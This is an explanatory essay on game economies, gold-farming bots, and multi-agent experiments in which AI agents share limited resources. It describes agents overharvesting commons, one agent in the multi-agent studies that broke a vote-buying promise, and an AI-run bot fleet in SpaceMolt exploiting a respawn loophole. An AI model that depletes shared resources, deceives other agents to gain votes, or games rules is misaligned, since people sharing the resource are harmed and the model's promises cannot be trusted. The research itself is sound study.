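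These prices fit the theory that bots make harvested goods cheaper, but they are not strong evidence for it. Players knew the change was coming and may have sold their stocks early, which would explain the fall in January. According to the wiki, mass inflation followed, because rewards from fights between players brought many new coins into the game. The wiki does not date the inflation precisely enough to separate its effect on prices from that of the bots. It is clear, though, that when swordfish were cheap, fighters paid less for food and players who fished for a living earned less.

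### Smaller obstacles for bots

Other rule changes burdened ordinary players much less. Shops in RuneScape once sold chaos and death runes, which players use up when casting spells, for well below what other players would pay. Bots stood in the shops and bought each new rune as it appeared. Jagex raised the shop price to about the market price, which removed the profit from reselling them. Honest players lost little, because they had rarely got the cheap runes. Shops also destroy the coins they take in, so part of the money that bots had kept as profit was now removed from the game.

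In 2017, Jagex proposed further obstacles for Old School RuneScape. For example, players would have to complete a quest called Eagles' Peak before trapping chinchompas, and start another before using the shields that protect them from dragon fire. Monks would also attack anyone who used magic to steal their wine. A person does a quest only once, but a bot farm has to repeat it for every account it replaces. If the quest takes an hour and a bot survives for ten, the farm loses a tenth of its working time. If the bot survives for 500 hours, the farm loses only 0.2%, so quest requirements work best when bots are detected quickly.

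### Selling gold officially

By 2013, Jagex had decided to compete with the farmers. In *An Important Message from Mod MMG*, its chief executive, Mark Gerhard, told players that bonds would "deal a death blow" to gold farming. A bond cost $5 at the time. Players who bought a bond in the game and resold it paid a tax of 10% of its market value, which removed gold from the game.

Gerhard also said that bonds would remedy the inflation farmers had caused, by stopping them from adding billions of coins a day. But selling a bond moves coins from one player to another without creating or destroying any. Gerhard's post includes a fictional veteran, Simon, who has saved a small fortune, and a newcomer, Sam, who wants better armour. If Sam buys coins from a farm, they may be new coins that a bot has just taken from monsters. If Sam sells Simon a bond instead, the coins already existed. Bonds should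 therefore slow inflation if they replace farms that bring new coins into the game. However, Sam immediately spends coins that Simon had left idle, so money changes hands faster, which could push prices up a little at first.

After a week, Jagex reported that the number of illicit trades had fallen by 61% and their value by 63%, in addition to the 81% fall in the wealth that farmers were bringing into the game. Bonds were not the only cause. In the same week, Jagex launched a better tool for analysing trades and banned tens of thousands of accounts that used unauthorised programs. Farms may also have paused to see what would happen, and a week is too short to tell. Jagex also had a commercial interest in reporting good results, because it was selling the bonds.

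In one week, RuneScape players redeemed bonds sold by Jagex for more than 800 years of membership and 3 million RuneCoins, a currency for the game's shop. Each bond bought 14 days or 160 RuneCoins, so players redeemed about 40,000 bonds, worth roughly $200,000. Some of these replaced subscriptions that players would have paid for anyway.

Jagex argued that bonds could undermine illicit gold without being as cheap. Later prices from Old School RuneScape, which got bonds in March 2015, show why this is partly true. In 2021–22, $6.99 bought about 4.8 million coins through a bond or 14 million from an illicit seller. A buyer who expected to lose the illicit coins two times out of three would do about equally well either way, and a buyer who also feared losing the account would find the bond attractive even if the risk were much lower. But many buyers evidently thought the risk was far smaller,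 since the illicit sites were still in business.

Bonds can also help bot owners. Jagex's *Membership Bonds & Easter* (2015) told players that killing green dragons could now fund their membership, and the same was true for bots. A bot making 500,000 coins an hour could earn the 4.8 million coins needed for two weeks of membership in under ten hours. Those coins would have sold for only about $2.40 on the illicit market, about a third of the bond's cash price. The owner also didn't need a credit card, whether their own or a stolen one. The honest player who sold the bond received farmed gold through a legal trade.

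Blizzard introduced a similar item, the WoW Token, to World of Warcraft in 2015. A player buys a Token from Blizzard for $20 and lists it on the auction house. Another player buys it with gold and exchanges it for 30 days of playing time, which normally costs about $15. Blizzard sets the price in gold and guarantees the seller the quoted amount. The buyer cannot resell the Token, so speculators cannot hoard Tokens as they could bonds.

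Blizzard has said less than Jagex about what happened to farming afterwards. In 2023, it added the Token to Wrath Classic, a re-release of one of the game's older expansions, where illicit gold sales were still a serious problem. Many players objected because raiding groups often auctioned the best equipment for gold. The Token let members of those groups buy power legally, so members who would not pay had to compete with those who did. Blizzard also charges $5 more for a Token than for a month's subscription, which gives it some interest in keeping gold desirable.

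### Diablo III's auction house

Blizzard went further in Diablo III, an action game in which players kill monsters for randomly generated equipment. In June 2012, a month after release, it opened an auction house where players could sell equipment to each other for real money, alongside one that used the game's gold. It later let them sell gold for real money too. Farmers no longer needed a website or secret deliveries. Blizzard charged $1 for each piece of equipment sold and 15% on gold sales. It took another 15% if the seller withdrew the money through PayPal. A farmer who sold $10 of gold could take home about $7.20, or 72%, slightly more than the 68% that the World of Warcraft retailer paid its supplier.

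This removed some of the dangers of buying from strangers but did not reduce the incentive to run bots, since their operators could now sell in the same market as everyone else. Blizzard had set a minimum price for gold, and when hyperinflation pushed gold's market value below that minimum, illicit sellers could undercut the official auction house. In May 2013, a fault in an update let some players duplicate gold through the auction house, and Blizzard had to take it offline while it found the accounts involved.

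The harm to honest players went beyond prices. Because millions of players' finds were on sale, a player could almost always buy something better than the next monster was likely to drop, so killing monsters became a way to earn money for shopping. Blizzard said this undermined the point of the game, and closed both auction houses on 18 March 2014.

It also made monsters drop fewer items, but ones that better suited the character who found them, and stopped players from selling most of the best equipment they found. This left farms with much less to sell, but it also kept honest players from trading good finds they couldn't use. An expansion came out a week after the auction house closed, so any change in the number of players that spring could have come from the new content, the better loot or the closure.

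## Experiments in which AI agents share a limited resource

In a real game, new content, bans and rule changes often arrive together, so it is hard to tell which effects came from harvesters alone. In a small world built for an experiment, researchers can change one thing at a time and use AI agents instead of scripted bots. Most of these experiments use a resource that regrows, like the field of herbs in the theory of open access, and test whether the agents leave enough of it to grow back.

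### Five agents and a lake

Most of the later experiments build on GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gave five AI agents, all running on the same model, a shared lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide privately how much to catch, then learn what everyone took and can discuss it. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If less than 5 tons are left, the fish die out. A run lasts at most 12 months, and an agent's reward is its total catch.

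If each of the five agents catches 10 tons from a full lake, 50 tons remain and double back to 100. The agents can repeat this every month and end the year with 120 tons each. If each catches 12 tons instead, 40 remain and the lake starts the next month at 80. Catching 12 tons each again leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month the agents catch those 40 tons, which empties the lake and leaves each agent with a total of 32 tons.

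An agent catches more if it is the only greedy one. Suppose one agent catches 20 tons while the other four catch 10 each. The lake falls to 80, and the group can catch only 30 tons the next month if the lake is to recover. If everyone shares that cut equally, the greedy agent gets 26 tons over the two months instead of 20, and each of the others gets 16. The group as a whole catches 10 tons less. As in the herb field, the agent that takes more has no reason to care about the others' losses unless they respond.

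The original results are now mostly of historical interest. Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five each at the lake, a sheep pasture and a polluted river, all with the same arithmetic. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full year in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6. Of the 13 models in the main results, eight never did, and several emptied the lake in the first month of every run.

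Poor reasoning seems to have caused much of this. When models chose a catch on their own, without a group, even the best picked a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. Scores on this test accounted for 92% of the differences in how long each model's groups lasted. The test may partly measure general ability, but a model that can't work out a sustainable catch will overfish the lake whatever its intentions.

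Piatti and colleagues then gave the agents a hint based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" They told the agents that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups given this hint lasted four months longer on average. The hint included the actual amount, so the agents may have benefited more from the arithmetic than from the moral principle.

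### When there is not enough for everyone

A full lake in GovSim regrows quickly enough to give everyone a good catch. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the shared resource was available in *Draining the Energy Commons*. They put four copies of one model in charge of four small electricity producers that share an energy reserve. Each producer needs 10 kWh a night and can cover 7.25 kWh with its own daytime surplus. For the other 2.75 kWh, the agent can draw on the reserve or the public grid, or switch off some of its demand.

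The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and regrows like the herb field, fastest when it is half full. The researchers changed only how fast it regrew. They told each agent to keep its own electricity running for the whole run and warned that heavy use could reduce later supply. The agents could not talk to each other or see what the others took. Each run had 24 rounds, though the agents didn't know the number, and each model played ten runs at each level of scarcity.

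The researchers measured how far the reserve fell, on average, below the half-full level at which it regrows fastest:

| Demand as a share of the fastest regrowth | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 110% | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 120% | 39% | 46% | 58% |

At the highest level of scarcity, the agents nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. They caused the depletion themselves, since more than 90% of the electricity they had to take from the grid came in the second half of the run.

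The agents could have avoided this with a small cut in use. At that level the four agents needed 11 kWh a round from a reserve that could regrow 9.17 kWh, so each would have had to give up a little under half a kWh, or about 5% of its nightly demand. The GPT agents held back somewhat. In the first half of the run they requested 1.04 times the fastest regrowth, compared with the 1.2 times needed to meet all their needs. But even a small excess is enough to eventually empty a reserve, because regrowth slows as the level falls.

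The agents' selfish goal does not fully explain the result either. The researchers calculated that four purely selfish producers who planned ahead would preserve the reserve if they valued each round 5% less than the one before, which makes electricity ten rounds away worth 60% as much as electricity now. At 10% less per round, electricity ten rounds away would be worth 35% as much, and the producers would drain the reserve about as badly as the AI agents did. The agents behaved like impatient planners, but they may have misunderstood how the reserve regrew.

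This calculation depends on there being only four producers. A patient producer has some reason to leave energy in the reserve, because it will get part of the benefit later. If newcomers could join whenever the reserve was full, they would take much of that benefit, and the producer would have less reason to leave energy there.

### Larger groups

GovSim has five agents, while a bot farm can have thousands. Running that many AI agents is expensive, so Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked models to write a strategy in ordinary language and then turn it into a program. The programs played the games without further help from the model. They are a cross between AI agents and gold-farming bots, since each follows a fixed script that an AI model wrote.

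The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies that served either the group or the player itself, using four different words for each attitude. They collected 512 strategies per model and attitude in each game. In the shared-resource game, which lasts 20 rounds, each player divides the stock by the number of players and takes either half of its share or all of it. The stock grows back completely if everyone takes half, but is permanently depleted if everyone takes their full share.

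Group size matters partly because one greedy player does less visible damage in a large group. One greedy player among three restrained ones reduces the stock at the start of the next round by about 16%, compared with less than 1% among 63 restrained ones. Willis and colleagues noticed that the strategies mostly reacted to the amount of stock left, so a strategy that punishes other players when the stock falls would hardly react to the first few greedy players in a group of 64.

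Strategies that Claude and GPT wrote to serve the group did well together in groups of up to 256. Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four whatever the mix of attitudes, but when 64 of its group-minded strategies played together, they earned only about half of the possible total.

The researchers also simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude for their assistant and tended to copy users who earned more. When the assistants played in groups of four, the users ended up earning 91% of the possible total, and 56% of them chose the group-minded attitude. In groups of 64, they ended up earning 15%, and 19% chose that attitude.

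The likely reason is that small groups sometimes consist entirely of restrained players, who then earn a lot and attract imitators. If half the users are group-minded, this happens in one in 16 groups of four. It almost never happens in groups of 64, so restrained players there nearly always share the resource with greedy players, who earn more than they do. Large groups also did worse in two other games, one about paying for a public good and one about preventing a disaster.

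Owners of gold-farming bots could plausibly imitate each other in this way, because they look hard for the most profitable methods. However, the simulated users could see each other's earnings and switch for free, while real owners guard their methods and have to spend money to change.

### Talking and collisions

In GovSim, the agents spent more than half of their conversation negotiating, and they usually agreed on limits that the lake could sustain. When Piatti and colleagues prevented the four best models from conversing, overuse rose by 22%. The agreements weren't binding, but the agents could see each other's catches, so they could notice when one broke a promise.

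Talking can also help agents avoid interfering with each other. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), agents share a supply of jobs instead of a stock that regrows. The jobs are multiple-choice questions, and 12 new ones appear each day. A correct answer earns 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, depending on difficulty, and agents who solve the same question split the reward. Generating each token, or fragment of text, uses energy, and larger models use more. A thousand tokens use 30 units for a model with 4 billion parameters and 45 for one with 9 billion. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down until another agent donates some.

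When two agents collide by solving the same 800-unit question, they get 400 units each, but each does all the thinking, so effort is wasted. In the standard version, the agents recommended actions to each other before choosing. Five small open models with the goal of maximising their own energy collided about 13 times in a 30-day run, compared with 21 times without the recommendations. Hansen and colleagues take this as a sign that discussion is vital for coordination.

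These numbers probably overstate the effect of discussion. Discussion uses energy, so without it the agents stayed active longer and more of them competed for the same jobs. In another version, the agents still held discussions, but larger models no longer used extra energy. All five agents stayed active throughout and collided 19 times, nearly as often as without discussion. Hansen and colleagues suggest that agents with plenty of energy had less reason to avoid collisions, which could also be true.

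Agents that run on the same model may be especially likely to go for the same resource. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of one model try to collect eight balls in ten steps without talking. If both reached for the same ball, neither got it. With the models' randomness turned off, the pair never finished, because both agents picked the same ball, failed, and changed their minds in the same way. Labeling them "Leader" and "Follower" did not help.

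Agents did better when a prompt made each one work out a division of labour for the whole team and then take the part that matched its role. In a version of GovSim without communication, the total harvest was 400 with this prompt and 207 with a prompt to predict the other agents' moves. An owner with many copies of one model could use such instructions to keep them from interfering with each other, but rival owners would have no shared list of roles to work from.

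### What the agents are told to want

The goal in the prompt can change what the agents do with the resource, even under the same rules. In the experiments by Willis and colleagues, strategies written for the group's benefit took less of the resource than selfish ones with all three models, and groups with more selfish strategies generally did worse.

A group goal worked less well in the Energy Society. When Hansen and colleagues told the agents to maximise everyone's total energy, the smaller models began donating to the two larger ones, which wasted energy and kept shutting down. One small model used 29% of its turns to donate. The three smaller models had each earned more than they spent under the selfish goal, but none of the five models did under the group goal. Restraint has no benefit in this world, because new jobs appear each day regardless of how many the agents solved the day before.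 The agents needed to give energy to the models that used it best, rather than to the larger ones.

Wording can affect how agents manage a shared resource even when it doesn't change their goal. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told GovSim agents how they regarded one another, for example how far they trusted each other's statements. Across four models and three kinds of relationship, groups of three generally managed the lake better with friendly relationships than with hostile ones, clearly so in 10 of 12 comparisons. But friendly wording did not reliably lead to better results than saying nothing about relationships, so some of the difference comes from hostile wording making results worse.

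### Rules that agents write and enforce

Nothing in GovSim enforces the agreements that agents make. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let the agents turn agreements into laws. After each round of fishing, the five agents could propose laws written as short computer programs. The system tested each proposal, the agents voted, and any law that won a majority ran automatically in every later round. Laws could limit catches, fine agents, move savings between them or expel a member. Rehm tried this with eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral, five runs each, and compared it with the same game without laws.

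In this version, every agent needs 7 tons of fish a round and drops out for good if its catch and savings fall short. Five agents therefore need 35. Rehm varied the size of the lake so that the sustainable catch was sometimes more than this and sometimes less:

| Final size of the lake | Sustainable catch | Nobody starved, without laws | Nobody starved, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tons | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
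| 65 tons | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 tons | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The percentages count runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. With plenty of fish, 9 more runs out of 40 succeeded with laws than without. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the difference is no longer statistically significant after a correction for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.21). Groups took more than the lake could sustain in about 20% of rounds, with or without laws. Claude Haiku 4.5 benefited most. Without laws, its groups lasted fewer than three rounds on average, but with them, four out of five lasted all 12 rounds without starvation. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws, dropping from three successful runs to one.

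When fish were scarce, catching slightly too many quickly became fatal. If the lake holds 65 tons and the five agents catch the 35 they need, the remaining 30 tons grow to 60. Repeating that catch reduces the lake to 50 tons and then to 30, which is too little to feed everyone. In the smallest lake, the sustainable catch of 28 tons feeds exactly four agents, so the group could last if it expelled one member early enough.

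Laws that would immediately expel a named agent made up 17% of the agents' proposals, but only 1.6% of them passed. Agents were much more willing to approve a future expulsion. In a separate test, Rehm had the models vote on versions of one law. It won 8% of votes when the ballot named the agent it would remove at once and 55% when the removal would happen later. Most voters mentioned the removal in their reasons for voting, so they had not overlooked it.

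Longer reasoning and initial savings both helped more than the right to make laws. When Rehm let the models reason at length before acting, the share of runs without starvation in the smallest lake rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all 11 successful groups had removed members. Giving the group 100 tons of savings at the start also raised the share to 27.5%, but ten of those 11 successful groups kept all five agents. The savings could cover the shortfall of 7 tons a round for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasted. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the share only to 15%, which could be due to chance.

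An agent expelled from one of these groups could not come back under a new name, whereas the owner of a banned bot can open another account. The system also recorded every catch correctly, so nobody had to detect cheating the way a game company does.

### Do newer models restrain themselves better?

Newer models are better at avoiding the crudest kind of overfishing, in which a single agent takes more than the whole group could sustainably take. In GovSim in 2024, this was 11% of catches for GPT-4o and 16% to 47% for the other models. In Rehm's experiment, it was never above about 1%. Even without laws, the large lake lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs, compared with 53% for the best model of 2024.

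The lake comparison makes the newer models look somewhat better than it should, because the 2024 figure includes the pasture and the river, which were harder than the lake. Agents in Rehm's game can also starve, and fewer agents catch fewer fish. Mistral Large 3 kept the fish from dying out in all five runs without laws, but on average fewer than two of its five agents were left at the end.

*[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025), a replication of the original experiment, also found progress, with models trained to reason doing better than general models of similar size. Older models benefited a lot from hints that stated the limit, while newer ones coped better when they had to infer it.

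But some apparent restraint may only reflect modest needs. GPT-5.4 Mini had a perfect record in Rehm's large lake without laws, where its agents caught an average of exactly 7 tons each per round, the minimum they needed. In a smaller, 65-ton lake, they ran it down and lost it after eight rounds in every run. The same model emptied the energy reserve in all ten runs at the highest level of scarcity. It seems to take what it needs and leave the rest, which protects a resource only while there is enough for everybody.

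More reasoning doesn't reliably fix this. In the energy experiment, a higher reasoning setting cut Gemini's average shortfall from 46% to 10% but made no clear difference to GPT or Grok. In Rehm's smallest lake, more reasoning helped most models, but Qwen 3.5 Flash did far worse, and its runs ended after about three rounds instead of ten.

None of these experiments used the strongest models of 2026, and many used small, cheap versions. The strongest models would probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes. They could still overharvest if their owners told them to maximise their own take, because overharvesting can be the best way to do that in a large group with no enforceable limit.

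### No prices and no free entry

These experiments test only the crowding part of the theory about bots. They show that AI agents can overharvest a shared resource without anyone intending it, and that this is more likely when the resource is scarce, when groups are large and when nobody can enforce a limit. They cannot show whether AI agents cause inflation, because the fish and the electricity have no price. An agent cannot sell the fish it catches, so a large catch cannot make fish cheaper or give anyone more money to spend on something else.

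The Energy Society comes closest to having a currency. Correct answers create energy (a faucet) and thinking destroys it (a sink). When larger models no longer had to use extra energy, all five agents gained more than they used, and the total stock of energy grew. But the agents had nothing to buy from one another, so there were no prices that this growth could raise.

The experiments also leave out free entry, which caused most of the damage in the herb field. The researchers set the number of agents, so nobody can add more when harvesting is profitable. In the closest test, by Piatti and colleagues, a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. The resource lasted the year in 5 of 15 runs, down from 8. A difference of three runs could be chance, but the average catch also fell by almost half. In one run, the other agents persuaded the newcomer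 to take less, which would be harder if a new one arrived every week.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that GovSim also simplifies by giving all agents the same role and the same right to harvest. In an online game, a bot can work all day while a person plays for two hours. The agents in these experiments also have to keep relying on the resource they deplete, whereas a bot owner can move to another server or game and leave the depleted area to the people who play there.

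## Simulated towns and online games run by AI agents

To find out whether AI agents cause inflation, researchers need a place where agents buy and sell things for money, and a few now exist. In one simulated town, AI agents earn wages and run businesses while the software records every payment. SpaceMolt, an online game for AI agents, has a much larger market, and anyone can add more agents to the game.

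### A town with a complete record of its money

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulation of the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 AI agents. The town has 762 businesses, most with menus, and 3,981 priced items. Agents work shifts for wages and buy food. Some own a business and can change its prices and pay. A standard run lasts two simulated weeks, and most runs used Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that the researchers ran themselves.

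Outside money passes through two recorded accounts, one for tourists' spending and one for the government. Otherwise, the seller receives whatever the buyer pays. After every simulated hour, the software compared its total for the agents' money with the sum of their wallets and bank balances. The two matched in all 41,328 hours of the 91 runs. A second program checked that each agent's balance had changed by exactly the sum of that agent's transactions.

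Any claim about inflation depends on a record of the money supply and of the payments actually made. Extra money, faster spending and a shortage of goods can all raise prices, and researchers who know that the money supply stayed constant can rule out the first cause. Otherwise, they could mistake a bug that duplicates payments for an effect of the agents' behaviour. AI agents can also announce payments that they never make. Stephens and Exton's simulated sword market lacked such a record.

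Regmi and colleagues compared towns where a tourist arrived every two hours with towns where six arrived every hour. Business revenue was 4.6 times as high in the busy towns, at 1.34 million rupees. About 50% more businesses made a sale, and each of them took in about three times as much. Wages were only 3% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Owners changed the prices of about 0.3% of menu items in both kinds of town, so the cafés' extra revenue came from selling more at the same prices.

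This doesn't show that an economy of AI agents is safe from inflation. Each town began with a full set of prices, and the agents changed a price only about 18 times in a run of roughly 28,000 actions. Extra money can't raise prices if sellers hardly ever think about them. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when business is good, but did not test this.

Businesses held 5.1 million rupees more wealth in the busy towns than in the quiet ones, but their revenue was only about 1.05 million rupees higher. The accounts don't explain this gap, though perhaps the measure of wealth includes something besides cash. The record of the agents' own money has no such gap.

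In another set of runs, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees to each of 20 randomly chosen agents, about a fifth of what the median agent owned. Thirteen days later, the agents still had 96.7% of it. They had spent about 200 rupees more than the other agents, or 4% of the grant, a difference that could be due to chance. Human households typically spend 20–50% of a windfall. Saving may have been sensible for the agents, since food is the only purchase among the actions the paper names. Players who buy farmed gold differ from these agents because they buy it to spend it.

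Two weeks may also be too short to see much change. The correlation between an agent's starting wealth and its final rank was 0.96 after two weeks, but fell to 0.83 in four runs of 12 weeks and 0.75 in a single run of 26 weeks. A two-week run could also miss slow inflation. In the earlier example of 200 coin-making bots and a 1% daily sink, the money stock would move only 13% of the way to its new level in that time.

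When the researchers replaced the Qwen model with gpt-oss-20b, median wealth was 23% lower and the agents' economic actions failed about twice as often. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, though with only six pairs of runs a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

The agents also had trouble starting conversations. About 97% of their invitations failed under Qwen, mostly because the software limited how many conversations an agent could be in. The agents received the same error message thousands of times and kept trying. Wages may have stayed flat partly because workers couldn't easily ask for a raise without being able to talk to their employers.

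### Agents that pay for their own thinking

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, built smaller and harsher worlds in which energy serves as money. Each world has six agents, which start with 38 units each. An agent loses 3 units a day and another 0.08 each time it calls its AI model, and it is permanently removed when it reaches zero. Three cybersecurity puzzles become available each day and pay 14, 22 and 34 units. Solved puzzles are the only faucet, and the daily and per-call charges are the sinks.

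In the 12 main worlds, which ran on GPT and DeepSeek models, the agents solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units. They also made 18,349 calls to their models, which at 0.08 units each would cost about 1,470 units, more than they earned even before the daily charge. The agents lasted about 11 days on average, whereas an agent that did nothing would have lasted into the 13th day.

An economy like this is useful for testing what agents do when somebody controls access to scarce work. It can't be used to study inflation, because the sinks removed far more energy than the puzzles created and no goods had market prices.

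In half of the main worlds, the agents elected a leader who decided which of them got the day's puzzles. In the other half, they held the same elections, but the software handed out the puzzles at random. Giving the leader this power increased inequality by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined access to puzzles with energy. But agents were, on average, more likely to get some work. The longest any agent went without a puzzle was 1.5 days shorter, and there were nearly three fewer days when nobody was assigned one.

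Control over the puzzles also gave agents something to trade for votes. One candidate promised another agent a puzzle in return for support, won, and then gave all three puzzles to others. It later admitted breaking the promise. There were only two such clear betrayals in all 24 worlds. The agents could also be generous. In the main worlds they made 86 transfers of energy. Of the 34 that went to agents about to run out, 30 kept the recipient going for at least another day.

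Most of this generosity depended on the danger of running out of energy. Zhang and Shang ran four worlds in which running out did no harm, and the number of transfers fell to one, compared with 41 in matching worlds where it was fatal. The agents still competed for puzzles.

### SpaceMolt's growing supply of credits

The online game SpaceMolt opened in early 2026 and has run almost continuously since. AI agents send text commands to a server to fly spaceships, mine asteroids, manufacture goods and fight. Their human owners mostly watch. AI also wrote the game's code (PC Gamer, *This space MMO was coded by AI, is played by AI*). The game's only currency is the credit.

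At first, agents sold their ore to computer-run stations at fixed prices. According to SpaceMolt's *We Built an Economy in Six Days* (2026), the developers opened an exchange on 13 February where players could post offers to buy and sell. They then gave each station an automated manager to buy supplies and sell what the station made, and gave each manager a million credits. Within a day, the managers had tied up 80% of their stations' assets in offers for goods that no player could yet make, so the money could not reach the miners. The developers fixed this by having managers cut back offers that stayed unfilled for too long.

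SpaceMolt published further totals in *We Have 700 AI Agents Playing a Game We Don't Really Understand* (2026) and *Month Two* (2026). Dividing credits by registered players gives the fourth column:

| Date in 2026 | Credits | Registered players | Credits per player | Share of wealth held by top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February | 179.9 million | 2,304 | 78,000 | about 90% |
| 20 March | over 700 million | about 3,400 | 206,000 | 83% |
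| 13 April | over 1.1 billion | about 4,735 | 232,000 | 89% |

The amount of money per player rose by a factor of 2.6 in the first 29 days. Prices may not have risen by the same 160%, because they also depend on how much of that money players spend and what there is to buy.

Players seem to have traded less often as credits piled up. They made about 170,000 trades in the exchange's first six days, or 28,000 a day. Over the next 29 days they made about 270,000 more, or 9,300 a day. The trades may have become larger, so these counts don't measure velocity, but they are a good reason not to assume that spending kept up with the money stock.

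The average is also a poor measure of what a typical player holds. If the top 10% held the same share of credits as of wealth, the other 90% averaged about 8,700 credits in February, 39,000 in March and 28,000 in April, a drop in April even though the overall average rose. According to SpaceMolt, a wave of new bot accounts with only their starting credits pulled the median down that month.

The totals may not be fully comparable either. SpaceMolt's February total includes credits in players' wallets, in storage and in unfilled offers, but it is unclear whether the later totals do too. A change in counting is still unlikely to explain most of the fourfold increase. The money stock rose quickly throughout, by about 18 million credits a day up to March and 17 million a day after that.

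### What happened to prices

SpaceMolt's developers described the economy as inflationary in February, and they may have been right. According to SpaceMolt's *Taxes & the Economy*, the server calculates an inflation index every week from actual sales, but the developers keep it for their own use. The clearest figure they have released is from March, when inflation in the components market swung by 231 points in six hours.

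A swing that fast is weak evidence about the money supply, which cannot have changed much in six hours. It may have happened without any component becoming more expensive, because the index uses average prices weighted by the quantity sold. Suppose a circuit board costs 10 credits and a reactor core costs 1,000, and cores make up 10% of sales. The average component sells for 109 credits. If a shipbuilder places a large order and cores rise to 35% of sales, the average becomes about 357. An index that averaged the two together would show inflation of 227%, although neither price had changed.

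Other prices moved in different directions while the money stock grew. Weapons became cheaper in the month to mid-April because agents made more of them than anyone wanted. Energy crystals had become so expensive that SpaceMolt's developers increased the supply of ore and added other ways of making the goods that depended on the crystals. The price of crystals then fell, though the developers still thought it was too high. Both declines fit the theory that harvesting or producing more of a good makes it cheaper.

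The best evidence on prices is from August, when a lone pirate, AetherWraith, wrecked a station belonging to Ironlight Combine, one of the game's factions (player teams). In the next 23 hours, Ironlight committed 196.6 million credits to rebuilding and rearming, about 16 times its usual rate, according to SpaceMolt's *AetherWraith Wrecked a Station. Then the Economy Moved* (2026). Ironlight accounted for 16% of the value of all purchases on the public market. Ten new guns alone required 32,000 steel plates.

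The average price of steel plate more than doubled because Ironlight bought up the cheap plates and then moved on to expensive ones. Other buyers could ignore the expensive plates, so the price they paid barely changed. The price of aluminium ore more than doubled for other buyers too. But across 126 actively traded items, the prices others paid were mostly flat or slightly lower, so SpaceMolt concluded that the increases were not general inflation.

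A rush of spending raised the prices of the goods that one rich buyer needed, much as the gold buyer in the earlier example bids up a rare sword without adding to the money stock. SpaceMolt's comparison also covers only the first 23 hours, and the effects of the money Ironlight had paid to others could have appeared later.

Trends over several months are harder to interpret because the rules change often. SpaceMolt's *Patch Notes* (2026) list 1,929 releases up to 29 November, more than six a day. Many only fix bugs, but some directly change prices. On 23 November, for example, the developers made wrecks yield far more scrap metal and introduced a machine that grinds one steel plate into six pieces of scrap. The price of scrap now cannot stay far above a sixth of the price of steel, because agents would otherwise buy steel and grind it. It would therefore be wrong to credit harvesters with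 a fall in the price of scrap that week.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote SpaceMolt's March and April posts, and SpaceMolt warns that it could not verify every detail. The main totals should be fairly reliable because they come directly from the game, but the stories about particular players are less so. In March, SpaceMolt reported 1,076 direct trades between players, outside the exchange. In April it reported three for the month and called this "a start", which suggests there had been none before.

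### Fleets and failed monopolies

Many of the accounts belong to the same owners. One owner ran the Kurarin fleet, more than 100 automated accounts that mined and traded across the game's five empires. In March, dozens of its ships self-destructed in coordinated waves so that the owner could collect the free equipment the game gave to players whose ships had been destroyed.

This loophole was a faucet for goods instead of credits. Equipment created without mining or manufacturing should lower equipment prices, though SpaceMolt does not report what happened to them. After the developers closed the loophole, the owner had the accounts kill each other to gain combat experience. As in the games with gold farmers, the rule change stopped one method but left the incentive to find another.

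A loophole can look dramatic and still have little effect on the money stock. Another group of bots died and came back 634 times in a single day in April, and SpaceMolt's developers could not work out why. The game now tops up a destroyed player's wallet to 100 credits. Even at the full 100 credits per death, those deaths would have added only 63,400 credits, less than half a percent of what the economy was gaining each day.

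When the Kurarin fleet retired, the number of events in the game fell by 56% overnight. If the fleet caused the whole drop, about 2% of registered accounts had been producing more than half of the activity. The fall is close to the 60% that Jagex reported after its mass ban in 2011. The drop in events probably means that one owner was crowding places where others wanted to mine. But events include everything from sales to self-destructions, so we can't tell how much ore the fleet took.

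Such fleets also make wealth figures harder to interpret. Another owner ran about 200 accounts and passed all their goods through one of them, which never left its station. If that account also held most of the fleet's wealth, the statistics would show one rich player and about 200 poor ones, although one person owned everything. An owner who spread the same wealth across 50 accounts would make the game look more equal than it was. New accounts with little money also raise the share of wealth held by the top 10%, even if the rich gain nothing.

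SpaceMolt noticed in February that the richest agents tended to run on the most capable models. These agents formed factions, negotiated and shared news about trade, while small models on home computers mostly mined and sold ore. The richest agents may well have earned more because their models were better, but an owner who pays for an expensive model may also spend more time on strategy.

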